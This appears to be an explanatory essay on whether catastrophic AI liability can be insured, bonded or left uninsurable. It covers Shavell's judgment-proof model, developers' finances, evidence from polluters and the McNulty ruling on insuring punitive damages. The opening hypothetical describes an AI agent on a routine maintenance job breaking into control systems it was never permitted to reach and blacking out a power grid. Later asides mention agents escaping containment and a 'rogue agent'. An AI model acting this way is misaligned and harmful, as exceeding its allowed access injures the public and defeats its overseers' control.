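# Should catastrophic AI liability be insured, bonded or left uninsurable?

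## Liability, insurance and bonds: the basic rules

Courts can order a company that injures people to pay them damages, and most companies buy insurance against this. But a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, might do more damage than its developer and insurers together could pay for. Lawyers, economists and insurers disagree about the remedy. Some want the law to stop developers from insuring against court-imposed penalties, arguing that a penalty someone else pays does not deter. Others want the law to make developers buy insurance, or put up money or a guarantee in advance, so that victims get paid and developers pay for the risk they create.

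Suppose a customer gives a routine network maintenance job to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent breaks into control systems it was never meant to reach and disables part of a regional power grid. Factories stop, food spoils, water pumps fail, and some patients who depend on powered equipment die. The losses come to $50 billion, about the low estimate for Superstorm Sandy in *Big cyber attack could cost $53bn in economic losses, Lloyd's warns* (Intelligent Insurer). *Business Blackout* (2015), a study by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, modeled a larger blackout in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC. It estimated the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

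The developer has a liability policy. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. A policy of that size would pay 0.6 percent of the blackout's cost. It might well pay nothing, since existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

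That leaves at least $49.7 billion. The developer pays next, until its money runs out. Some victims have their own insurance, but in the Lloyd's scenario insurers pay only $21.4 billion in claims, less than a tenth of the loss, based on figures in Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact on insurance* (2015). A similar share here would be about $4.4 billion. The households and businesses that lost power bear the rest, unless a government decides to share it.

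### What the developer owes

How much of the $50 billion the developer owes depends on tort law, the rules under which injured people can sue whoever injured them. Its broadest rule is negligence, which *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes as a general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical injuries. A company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it (Lawfare, 2024). AI developers' contracts protect them well against claims by their own customers, but not against claims by people outside those contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees (CSIS), but the cap doesn't apply to a hospital that never signed them.

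The hospital still has to show that the developer left out some precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and the evidence is in the developer's files. Victims who suffered only financial loss have a harder case. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The family of a patient who died can sue, and the owner of a cold store full of ruined food has a fair claim, but a software firm that only lost a week's sales probably has none. Of the five kinds of loss that Canadian Underwriter lists from the Lloyd's scenario, only one is physical damage; the others are lost revenue, indirect losses along supply chains and long-term economic effects. So the developer might never owe a good part of the $50 billion.

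Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. For example, someone who blasts dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the resulting injuries even after taking reasonable precautions (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*). Courts apply strict liability only to uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Under a related rule, products liability, sellers are liable when a defect in a product's design, manufacture or instructions hurts someone. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause.

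Under either rule the ordinary remedy is compensatory damages, the money a court awards to make good a victim's loss. The prospect of paying damages also gives a developer a reason to prevent harm. Suppose the developer could spend $20 million a year on stronger containment, and that this would cut the yearly chance of the blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected harm would fall by 0.0005 × $50 billion, or $25 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. Without liability, the developer would pay the $20 million while the benefit went mostly to other people. If it expects to owe the full $50 billion for a blackout, the precaution saves it $25 million a year in expected damages, which is more than the precaution costs. Economists call the level of care efficient when one more dollar of precaution would prevent just one more dollar of expected harm.

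Negligence and strict liability both encourage the developer to buy this precaution, if courts work well. They differ on the remaining 1-in-2,000 chance of harm. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for that risk under negligence, but under strict liability it still faces an expected $25 million a year in damages. That gives it a reason to look for precautions no court would have thought to demand, or to deploy fewer agents. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability may keep useful models off the market, because developers would pay for all the harm their models cause without collecting all the benefits they bring to outsiders.

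The arithmetic also holds only if the developer can pay. A company with too few assets to cover the damages it might owe is judgment-proof, and the threat of those damages deters it less than it should.

Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation, to punish or deter. English and Australian lawyers call them exemplary damages. Courts do not normally award them for ordinary carelessness. A jury might award them if the developer's managers had watched the agent escape its containment in testing and released it anyway to meet a launch date. Some scholars would also use them after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but revealed a risk of catastrophe. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wants courts to set such awards according to the size of the disaster that the developer's practices nearly caused. The same essay discusses a July 2026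 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which featured weakened safeguards and failed containment, the sort of faults that a much graver accident would involve.

### How a liability policy works

Liability insurance pays damages that the insured owes to others, up to a limit. Unlike insurance on one's own building or income, it pays only after someone else makes a claim against the insured. A developer that expects no liability therefore has no reason to buy it, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that a state cannot fix this just by requiring insurance.

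The developer pays a premium, usually for a year of cover. It pays the first part of any claim itself, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. With a deductible of $10 million and a limit of $300 million above it, the insurer pays nothing on a $5 million claim, $190 million on a $200 million claim and $300 million on the $50 billion blackout. Policies commonly have a limit for the whole policy period and a lower one for each wrongful act. In Trout's example, a company with $5 million of cover per claim suffers a data breach and faces fifty lawsuits over it. The insurer pays $5 million in total, because the suits stem from one event. Thousands of suits over one blackout could likewise share a single limit.

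Exclusions remove certain kinds of loss from a policy. Insurers commonly exclude losses from war and nuclear accidents, and have recently begun to exclude losses from AI. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous, so a developer whose policy does not mention AI may have more cover than its insurer intended.

Insurers buy reinsurance, in which another company bears part of their losses in return for part of the premium. This lets them sell larger policies than their own capital would support. Reinsurance works when losses are mostly independent of one another. If the same faulty model harms thousands of policyholders in the same week, sharing the losses among companies helps much less.

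Insurance can create moral hazard, meaning that the insured has less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. Suppose an accident would cost $300 million, and a precaution costing $100,000 a year would lower its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would reduce expected losses by $300,000 a year, so an uninsured developer able to pay the $300 million would take it. If the developer had full cover at a fixed premium, the insurer would receive that whole benefit, and the developer would save money by skipping the precaution. Trout notes that this effect can be larger when the policy limit is higher.

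Insurers have several ways to reduce moral hazard. The deductible leaves the developer to bear part of the loss from every accident. A risk-based premium, which is lower for companies that take more precautions, can restore the missing $300,000, but only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place. Insurers therefore inspect and monitor, and may refuse cover to a company that will not adopt certain practices. They also investigate after an accident, and can decline to pay if the insured broke the terms of the policy, for instance through gross negligence. Some also coach their customers or pay for safety research. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard created by the cover. Nobody disputes that such cases exist, but there is disagreement about how common they are.

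A developer can also back its promise to pay in other ways. Under a surety bond, a third party promises to pay if the developer does not, and can then recover the money from the developer. Cash collateral is money that the developer deposits in advance for victims to claim against and cannot withdraw. A catastrophe bond pays investors interest unless a defined disaster occurs, in which case their money is used to pay claims. A captive insurer is owned by the company it insures. Unless it buys reinsurance, it adds no outside money, and CSIS calls it "a balance sheet partition". Under a financial responsibility rule, a company must show in advance that it can pay for harm up to a set sum, but it can choose whether to do so with insurance, a bond, collateral or its own assets.

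### Two meanings of "uninsurable"

People who call a liability uninsurable may mean that the law forbids insuring it, even though insurers might be willing to cover it. For example, a court or legislature can decide that letting an insurer pay would defeat the purpose of punitive damages, and make any policy that covers them unenforceable to that extent.

Or they may mean that nobody will sell the cover, even though it is legal. Insurers lack reliable data on AI losses and fear that the losses could be enormous, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). The industry's usual checklist for new risks, drawn up by the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner in 1982, covers both meanings, since its nine criteria include legal permissibility and the maximum possible loss. A legislature can lift a legal ban, but passing a law does not give insurers the capital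 to pay for a trillion-dollar blackout. Requiring companies to buy a policy that nobody sells would amount to ordering them to stop work.

Much of the dispute over AI liability is easier to follow if one separates three sums of money. The first is compensation, the part of the $50 billion that the developer owes to the people it harmed. The second is punitive damages, the penalty that a jury might add. The third is the losses that remain after the developer, its insurers and its investors have paid all they can. A ban on insuring punitive damages affects only the penalty, so the developer could still insure every dollar of compensation. A duty to insure helps victims within what Weil calls the "insurable layer", the range of losses that private insurers and investors can pay. Beyond that layer, the main source of money is a backstop, a government promise to pay the remaining losses. Someone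 could consistently favour compulsory insurance for compensation, a ban on insuring penalties and a backstop for the rest.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, AI developers are subject to ordinary tort law. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A California statute bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

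The Trump administration is relying on this existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Eastland also reports that legal experts doubt the law is ready. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the company that built an agent and the customer who deployed it. In the power-grid case, both would probably be defendants and blame each other.

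No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, though there are proposals to do so. The frontier AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's act does not focus on liability for harm and caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). China has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get, which CSIS describes as a way to speed up adoption. For now, how much a developer could pay after a disaster depends on what it owns and what insurance it has chosen, and been able, to buy.

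## Whether AI developers could pay for the largest harms

Some developers could pay for the $50 billion blackout. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported more than twice that sum in cash and short-term investments when it filed to go public in October 2026. But a $1 trillion disaster would ruin it, and the victims would bear most of the losses.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why people are less careful when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. A person or company that owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, and so has no more reason to avoid that accident than one that causes $30,000 of harm.

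Suppose a firm with assets A might cause an accident that costs other people L. It spends x on care. The chance of the accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before. Society does best when care and expected harm together cost as little as possible, so it wants to minimize

x + p(x)·L

A strictly liable firm adds up only its own costs, and it can never pay out more than its assets. It minimizes

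x + p(x)·min(A, L)

where min(A, L) means whichever of the two is smaller. If the firm owns at least as much as it might destroy, the two sums are identical and it takes the efficient level of care. If it owns less, it stops too soon. Care is efficient at the point where −p′(x)·L = 1. The firm stops at −p′(x)·A = 1, where one more dollar lowers its own expected payment by just one dollar. When A is a tenth of L, the firm stops while another dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm. With few enough assets, Shavell shows, it takes no care at all.

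Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, roughly as much as the most extreme version of the Lloyd's blackout, and the developer has $100 billion. Suppose also that the disaster has an illustrative 1 percent chance of happening each year, and that a precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance.

The precaution lowers expected harm by 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year. That benefit to society exceeds the precaution's $2 billion cost, so the developer ought to buy it. But the developer's own expected payment falls only from 1 percent of $100 billion to 0.5 percent of $100 billion, a saving of $0.5 billion. This is less than the precaution costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

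This developer is not indifferent to safety. It would buy the same precaution at any price below $0.5 billion, and it would pay the full $2 billion if it had more than $400 billion to lose, which is still well short of the trillion. What it skips are the expensive precautions. (Shavell treats care as effort, to keep the mathematics simple. If care costs money, a developer that has spent $2 billion on it has only $98 billion left to lose, which raises its saving from $500 million to $510 million.)

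The developer will also engage in too much risky activity. Without the precaution, its agent creates $10 billion a year of expected harm, of which the developer expects to pay $1 billion. If the agent's benefit is $3 billion a year, all of it profit for the developer, the developer will deploy it even though the expected harm is more than three times the benefit. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

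Negligence law reduces the problem of too little care. A careful developer owes nothing under that rule, so buying the precaution removes the whole $1 billion of expected payments instead of half. That saving still doesn't justify spending $2 billion, but the developer would now need $200 billion in assets, not $400 billion, for the purchase to be worthwhile. This advantage depends on whether courts can tell, after the disaster, which precautions the developer should have taken, and negligence law does nothing to reduce excessive activity.

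Shavell's model also explains why a developer might not insure voluntarily, even if someone offered the cover. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be 1 percent, or $10 billion a year. Nine-tenths of that premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the model, a firm in this position buys no cover if it is neutral about risk, or if it dislikes risk but its assets are below a certain level.

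Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a minimum level of assets. Regulators can also order precautions directly if they know which ones work, but this leaves firms with too much incentive to engage in the risky activity. The threat of prison may deter managers even when their company has nothing left to lose. The law can also hold a richer party, such as a parent company, liable for the harm.

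### What developers own

Anthropic's filing showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The company had raised $65 billion of new money in late May. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a loss of $80 billion for the period, but nearly all of that came from revaluing convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares, and involved no cash. Excluding that and some other items, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. The business brought in about $3.45 billion of cash after capital spending.

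The filing also lists $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion (70 percent) of these, so it must pay that amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives somewhat different totals of $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. By either count, the company has committed to pay its suppliers five or six times the money it holds.

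The share sale in November raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Not all of it went to the company, because existing shareholders planned to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Adding the whole amount to the $122 billion therefore gives a generous estimate of Anthropic's cash, a little over $200 billion. In the worked example, a developer with $200 billion at stake would save $1 billion a year by taking the precaution, but would still decline it under strict liability.

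OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122 percent, according to figures from the news site The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That implies an operating loss of close to $7 billion. These figures are unaudited and second-hand, but a company with losses on that scale would have to pay a large judgment with money it had already raised from investors or could still raise.

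Google develops its AI models as part of a much larger business. Trout found that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Trout put the annualized revenue of the French developer Mistral at about $30 million and that of the Canadian developer Cohere at about $100 million. A $1 billion judgment could put companies of that size out of business.

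The share of a loss that a developer could pay depends as much on the size of the loss as on the size of the developer. The table shows the largest share it could pay if it could turn all its assets into cash and had no other debts. The $500 billion column represents a large technology group. The biggest loss, $16 trillion, is the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers' 2020 estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States, including early deaths and ill health as well as lost output. An engineered pandemic could plausibly do as much damage.

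| Loss | Developer with $100 billion | Developer with $200 billion | Developer with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| $16 trillion | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

Any of these three developers could manage the expense of a $1 billion accident. Paying for a $100 billion accident would take everything the first developer has. Anthropic could in principle pay for it in cash, but would then struggle to pay for its computing contracts. At the pace of early 2026, it would need more than 14 years of cash flow to earn the money back, though its revenue has been growing much too fast for that pace to be a good forecast. A loss of $16 trillion is so large that the differences among the developers hardly matter.

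The incentive to prevent harm stops growing once the loss exceeds the developer's assets. A developer with $100 billion saves an expected $0.5 billion a year by halving a 1 percent annual risk, whether the disaster would cost $100 billion, $1 trillion or $16 trillion. The benefit to society rises with the size of the disaster, from $0.5 billion to $5 billion to $80 billion a year. The developer would also gain nothing by reducing a $16 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it. If the worst AI risks are pandemics, liability on its own gives developers no more reason to prevent them than to prevent accidents a hundredth of the size.

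### Why market value overstates the ability to pay

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Although that is more than the cost of the $1 trillion disaster, the company can't pay victims directly with its market value, which is what investors think its future profits are worth. It would have to sell new shares or borrow, and the buyers and lenders would know that their money was going to claimants.

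Anthropic could also be worth much less after a disaster. When its shares began trading on Nasdaq, they jumped to $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That half-trillion-dollar gain came from a change in what investors would pay, which could reverse as quickly. Anthropic must keep paying for computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Regulators might also order it to withdraw the model that caused the harm. Trout observes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly algorithms, brands and staff. These are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and the staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce agreements that bar them from doing so.

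Victims also have to share what is left with other creditors. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral have first claim on it, and accident victims normally have no priority over other creditors for the rest. If our developer with $100 billion in assets had pledged $60 billion of them to lenders, victims could collect at most $40 billion, and the $2 billion precaution would be worth only $0.2 billion a year to the owners.

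Suppliers with unpaid contracts would also have claims on a failed developer's assets. Suppose Anthropic failed with $200 billion in cash, its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion and the victims claimed $1 trillion. If both groups received the same fraction of their claims, the victims would get about $139 billion, or 14% of what they claimed. The suppliers would probably claim less than the full amount, because they could rent the capacity to somebody else.

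AI developers don't own all the equipment they use. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic leases chips from a separate company that bought them from Google. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. People harmed by Anthropic's AI could not seize those chips to collect damages, because Anthropic doesn't own them.

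Companies can also decide in advance which assets victims can reach. Limited liability means that a corporation's owners, including a parent company, do not normally have to pay its debts. A large group could place its riskiest AI agents in a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets. If the parent owed nothing for the $1 trillion disaster, halving the subsidiary's risk of causing it would save the group an average of only $5 million a year.

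The separation doesn't always protect the parent. A parent that ran the agent itself would be liable for its own conduct, and Google sells AI models under its own name. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay if those owners have abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. Ordinary oversight, such as appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget, is generally not enough to make a parent liable. PitchBook (2026) describes Anthropic as a single corporate entity and OpenAI as a group of several. Claimants against OpenAI would therefore have to establish which entity owed them money and what that entity owned, though the structure is not evidence that OpenAI arranged itself to avoid liability.

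Shareholders generally have no duty to rescue a company, so their wealth does not ensure that it can pay for the harm it causes. Trout considers Elon Musk's AI company xAI less likely to be judgment-proof (unable to pay court-ordered damages), partly because of Musk's personal fortune, which was about $374 billion in 2025. But that money would generally be available to xAI only if Musk chose to provide it.

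### Evidence from polluters

Nobody has yet observed how AI developers respond to a change in how much they could lose. There is good evidence on industrial polluters, because American courts have changed the rules on how much they could lose for some of them but not for others.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when parent companies became less likely to pay for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the 1980 federal law known as Superfund, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up. The bill can exceed a polluter's assets. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of each claim.

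Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Courts in seven regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, and some of them required only that it had the power to do so. Courts in the other four regions made the parent pay only if the corporate veil could be pierced. Then the Supreme Court, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, adopted a narrow national rule that a parent pays only if the veil can be pierced or if it operated the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parent companies with plants in the seven regions protection that those in the other four already had.

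Akey and Appel used this to separate the effect of the ruling from other changes in the chemical and metal industries. They took the change in toxic emissions at plants in the seven regions and subtracted the change at plants in the other four, a method called difference-in-differences. Their data came from federal pollution records for 1994 to 2003 and covered plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. They also adjusted for trends at each parent company and for each chemical, so that a company polluting more everywhere would not distort the result.

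In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released an estimated 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than they would have without it. They made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment, so increased production does not explain the extra pollution.

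Two details fit Shavell's model particularly well. The increase was concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, where the parent was most likely to have faced a bill that the subsidiary couldn't pay. The plants also did not cut back on improvements to record keeping and similar operating practices, which presumably cost less than new equipment. Like the developer in the example, they seem to have dropped only the more expensive precautions.

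Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, studied a ruling that had the opposite effect. In *United States v. Apex Oil* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that a company still had to clean up its old contamination after reorganizing in bankruptcy. In practice, this put clean-up ahead of some of the money owed to lenders. According to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, companies that operated only in those states then cut their on-site releases of toxic chemicals by 12 to 30 percent by switching to sounder disposal methods. Many of their lenders added stricter toxic-waste terms to their loans.

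The lenders' response suggests a way to deter a company whose shareholders have little left to lose. Before the ruling, a lender to a struggling polluter could expect bankruptcy to wipe out the clean-up bill, leaving more money to repay the loan. Afterward, the bill survived bankruptcy, partly at the lender's expense. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains that this gave lenders a stronger reason to press such firms to pollute less. If the victims of an AI disaster were paid before a developer's lenders, the lenders would have a similar reason to ask about containment before financing the next data center.

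In a companion study, Ohlrogge followed about 350 companies that went bankrupt while subject to water pollution limits. As they approached bankruptcy, their rate of excessive pollution rose by 50 percent and their serious violations by 80 percent. Both returned to earlier levels after the companies filed. This study has no court ruling to help show whether liability incentives caused the increases, and a company short of cash may neglect its equipment without thinking about liability, though the effect on victims is much the same.

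The two court rulings are persuasive evidence that the threat of paying changes behavior. Plants polluted more when their parent companies had less to lose, and borrowers polluted less when their lenders had more to lose. The effects are moderate, though, and AI developers might respond less than polluters did, even with all their assets at risk. Toxic waste accumulates where managers can measure it, and they can budget for the average Superfund clean-up, which costs $43 million. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster is easier to ignore.

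### How judgment-proof are the leading developers?

In December 2025, Trout used company figures from the middle of that year to assess whether an AI developer could survive owing $20 billion, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Trout thought it very implausible that owing that much would ruin Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but entirely plausible that it would ruin many of the start-ups. OpenAI probably lacked the cash, though it might be able to raise more. Its investors might also panic and start a fire sale.

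Part of this is already out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and put its annualized revenue at about $2 billion, but by October 2026 the company had six times the $20 billion test amount in cash alone. Trout had warned that start-ups would probably end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and Anthropic is now in the second group, at least for a $20 billion loss.

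Trout also concluded that a lack of assets was not the most serious distortion in the industry, contrary to Weil's work and Trout's own earlier view. Shavell's model includes only what a company owns today, but real owners also care about future profits and anything else they would lose in bankruptcy. Trout asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently.

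The objection about future profits changes the result of the worked example. Suppose the developer has $100 billion in cash but its shares are worth $1.5 trillion, and the disaster would make them worthless. Halving a 1 percent annual chance of disaster is then worth $7.5 billion a year to the shareholders, so they should want the $2 billion precaution after all. Market value may be a better measure than cash of what the owners stand to lose, even though it is a poor measure of how much victims could collect.

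Trout doubts that shareholders' fears decide how much care developers take, which makes that less reassuring. A start-up that falls behind its rivals may lose its investors within a year or two, whereas the catastrophe may never happen. Work on preventing rare disasters brings in few customers, and competitors can copy much of what a developer learns from it. Founders are often overconfident. If a precaution also delays the next model by three months, it may cost the developer far more than $2 billion. If Trout is right, a developer with a trillion dollars to lose could still take too little care, and giving it more to lose would only partly help.

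Trout's argument about the cash reserve is weaker for the largest harms. An extra $20 billion would change little because it is small compared with what the leading developers already own. It is smaller still compared with a $1 trillion disaster, for which every developer in the table is judgment-proof, including the one with $500 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors that insurers, possibly even all of them together, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

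Trout's figures support a fair objection to requiring every developer to insure against mid-sized harms. A developer with $200 billion would pay for a $1 billion or $20 billion accident out of its own money, so it already bears the full cost of its carelessness. Forcing it to buy $20 billion of cover would not give it any more to lose, and could make it less careful if the insurer failed to check its precautions. The requirement would do more good at a developer the size of Cohere or Mistral, which could cause a $20 billion accident but pay for very little of it.

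The objection is strongest for a company like Alphabet, which has large and varied profits, and weaker for a developer whose wealth is mostly cash it has already promised to spend. Lawsuits over a disaster could take years, and victims can collect only from what the company still has when they win. Anthropic, for example, has $441 billion of computing bills it cannot cancel, which is more than twice its cash, even counting everything investors paid in the November share sale.

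## The case for keeping penalties uninsured

A developer that could never pay for a $1 trillion disaster could still pay a large penalty for a smaller accident with the same causes. That penalty should make the developer more careful, unless an insurer pays it. In a case about a drunk driver, American judges set out the classic argument for banning such insurance.

### The McNulty decision

Walter Smith was driving drunk in Florida, at 80 miles an hour or more, when he hit the back of Edward McNulty's car. McNulty suffered permanent brain damage. Smith drove on for twelve miles, until he ran out of gas and the police arrested him. A jury awarded McNulty $37,500 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages. Smith had a $50,000 liability policy, and a trial judge ordered his insurer to pay up to that limit.

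The insurer appealed. In *Northwestern National Casualty Company v. McNulty* (1962), the Fifth Circuit held that the insurer owed the compensatory damages but none of the punitive damages. The court said that insurance against punitive damages was contrary to public policy, so courts should not enforce it even if a policy expressly promised it.

Judge John Minor Wisdom, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that compensation relieves an innocent person of a loss whether the driver or an insurer pays. Punitive damages would neither punish Smith nor deter others if his insurer paid them, and McNulty did not need them to cover his losses because the $37,500 had already done that. Everyone agreed that courts would not enforce insurance against criminal fines. Wisdom thought the same rule should apply to a civil punishment, since a person who can insure against punishment "gains a freedom of misconduct".

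Insurance would also make sober drivers pay Smith's penalty, because an insurer that has to pay punitive damages will raise its premiums. Wisdom wrote that "society would then be punishing itself for the wrong committed by the insured."

Wisdom also saw practical problems. The insurer had rejected a $35,000 settlement offer. It then admitted at trial that Smith owed compensation, without having told him that it would not pay punitive damages. Jurors setting punitive damages may hear how rich the defendant is, but normally not whether he has insurance. Wisdom also cited a Missouri court's approval of $25,000 in punitive damages for a plaintiff whose actual damages were one dollar, which he thought was justifiable only as punishment, and only if the wrongdoer paid.

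Wisdom's point about premiums applies more strongly to frontier AI, because so few companies would buy this kind of cover. Suppose one of them released an agent that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, and its insurer paid a $10 billion penalty. The insurer would try to recover the money by charging every AI developer more. A company that had delayed its own launch to fix a containment problem would then be helping to pay its competitor's penalty.

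Insurance would also take away a reason for the managers to delay the release. Suppose that fixing the problem would take three months and cost the company $200 million in profit, while releasing the agent now would add 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that triggers the $10 billion penalty. If the company must pay the penalty itself, releasing now has an expected cost of $500 million, so it should wait. If it has already bought full cover at a price fixed for the year, it loses nothing by going ahead. The insurer can't charge for the added risk, because it set the premium before the managers decided and hasn't seen the test results.

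The best argument for banning insurance against punitive damages is that insurers will find the risk hard to price. Courts usually reserve these damages for people who knew about a danger and ignored it, and it is hard to predict which dangers managers will choose to ignore.

### Punishment and deterrence

Wisdom treated punishment and deterrence as parts of one argument, but someone can accept either without the other. On a retributive view, a wrongdoer deserves to lose something whether or not the loss changes anybody's behavior. If an insurer knew exactly how reckless each customer was and charged accordingly, careful customers would no longer subsidize reckless ones, but a reckless company that hurt people would pay no more than an equally reckless company that happened to hurt no one. A retributivist can object to that. Someone who cares only about deterrence has no reason to object,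 because both companies faced the full expected cost of their recklessness.

Retribution makes more sense for a driver than for a corporation. Smith chose to drink and drive, and he would have felt the loss of $20,000. When a company pays $10 billion, the money comes from its shareholders, most of whom knew nothing about the decision to release the agent. Wisdom thought it pointless to punish an insurer that had done no wrong, and one could say the same of punishing a pension fund that owns a few of the developer's shares. A defender of the ban can reply that shareholders keep the profits from a rushed launch and can replace the managers. This is a good reason to use the ban as a deterrent, but it doesn't justify the ban as retribution.

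Writing for the Fifth Circuit, Wisdom accepted that an employer may insure against punitive damages for an employee's wrong if the employer took no part in it. A corporation acts through its employees, so whether it took part depends on whose decisions count as its own. A chief executive's order to launch presumably counts, but an engineer's secret decision to switch off a monitor might not. Weil and colleagues consider it possible, but not likely, that courts will come to treat AI agents like employees. If courts did, a developer could argue that it should be allowed to insure against punitive damages for what a rogue agent did.

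Judge Walter Gewin agreed with the result in McNulty's case but doubted the rule would deter anyone. States already threatened dangerous drivers with criminal penalties, and if those did not stop them, Gewin saw little reason to think losing insurance cover would. He expected the opposite effect, because insurers taught the public about dangerous driving and might do less of this if they no longer paid for the results. He also thought the majority had paid too little attention to injured people, who collect less when a defendant has no cover.

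Gewin's doubt is more convincing for drunk drivers than for companies. The polluters in Akey and Appel's study changed their behavior after a technical ruling on parent companies' liability. A developer with a legal department would notice that it could no longer insure a $10 billion penalty.

### Penalties as a correction for missing lawsuits

Economists have a different account of what punitive damages are for, and it weakens the case for a ban. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (whose model of judgment-proof companies appeared earlier) argued that these awards should make up for the times when a wrongdoer escapes paying. If a company that causes harm H has a probability s of being held liable for it, then its total damages when it does lose should be

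H / s

Suppose each of a company's data leaks does $1 million of harm, but victims trace only one leak in four to the company. The company should pay $4 million for each leak they trace, with $1 million as compensation and $3 million as punitive damages. It will then pay an average of $4 million for every four leaks, which matches the harm they do and gives it the right incentive to prevent them. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the company was malicious or merely unlucky.

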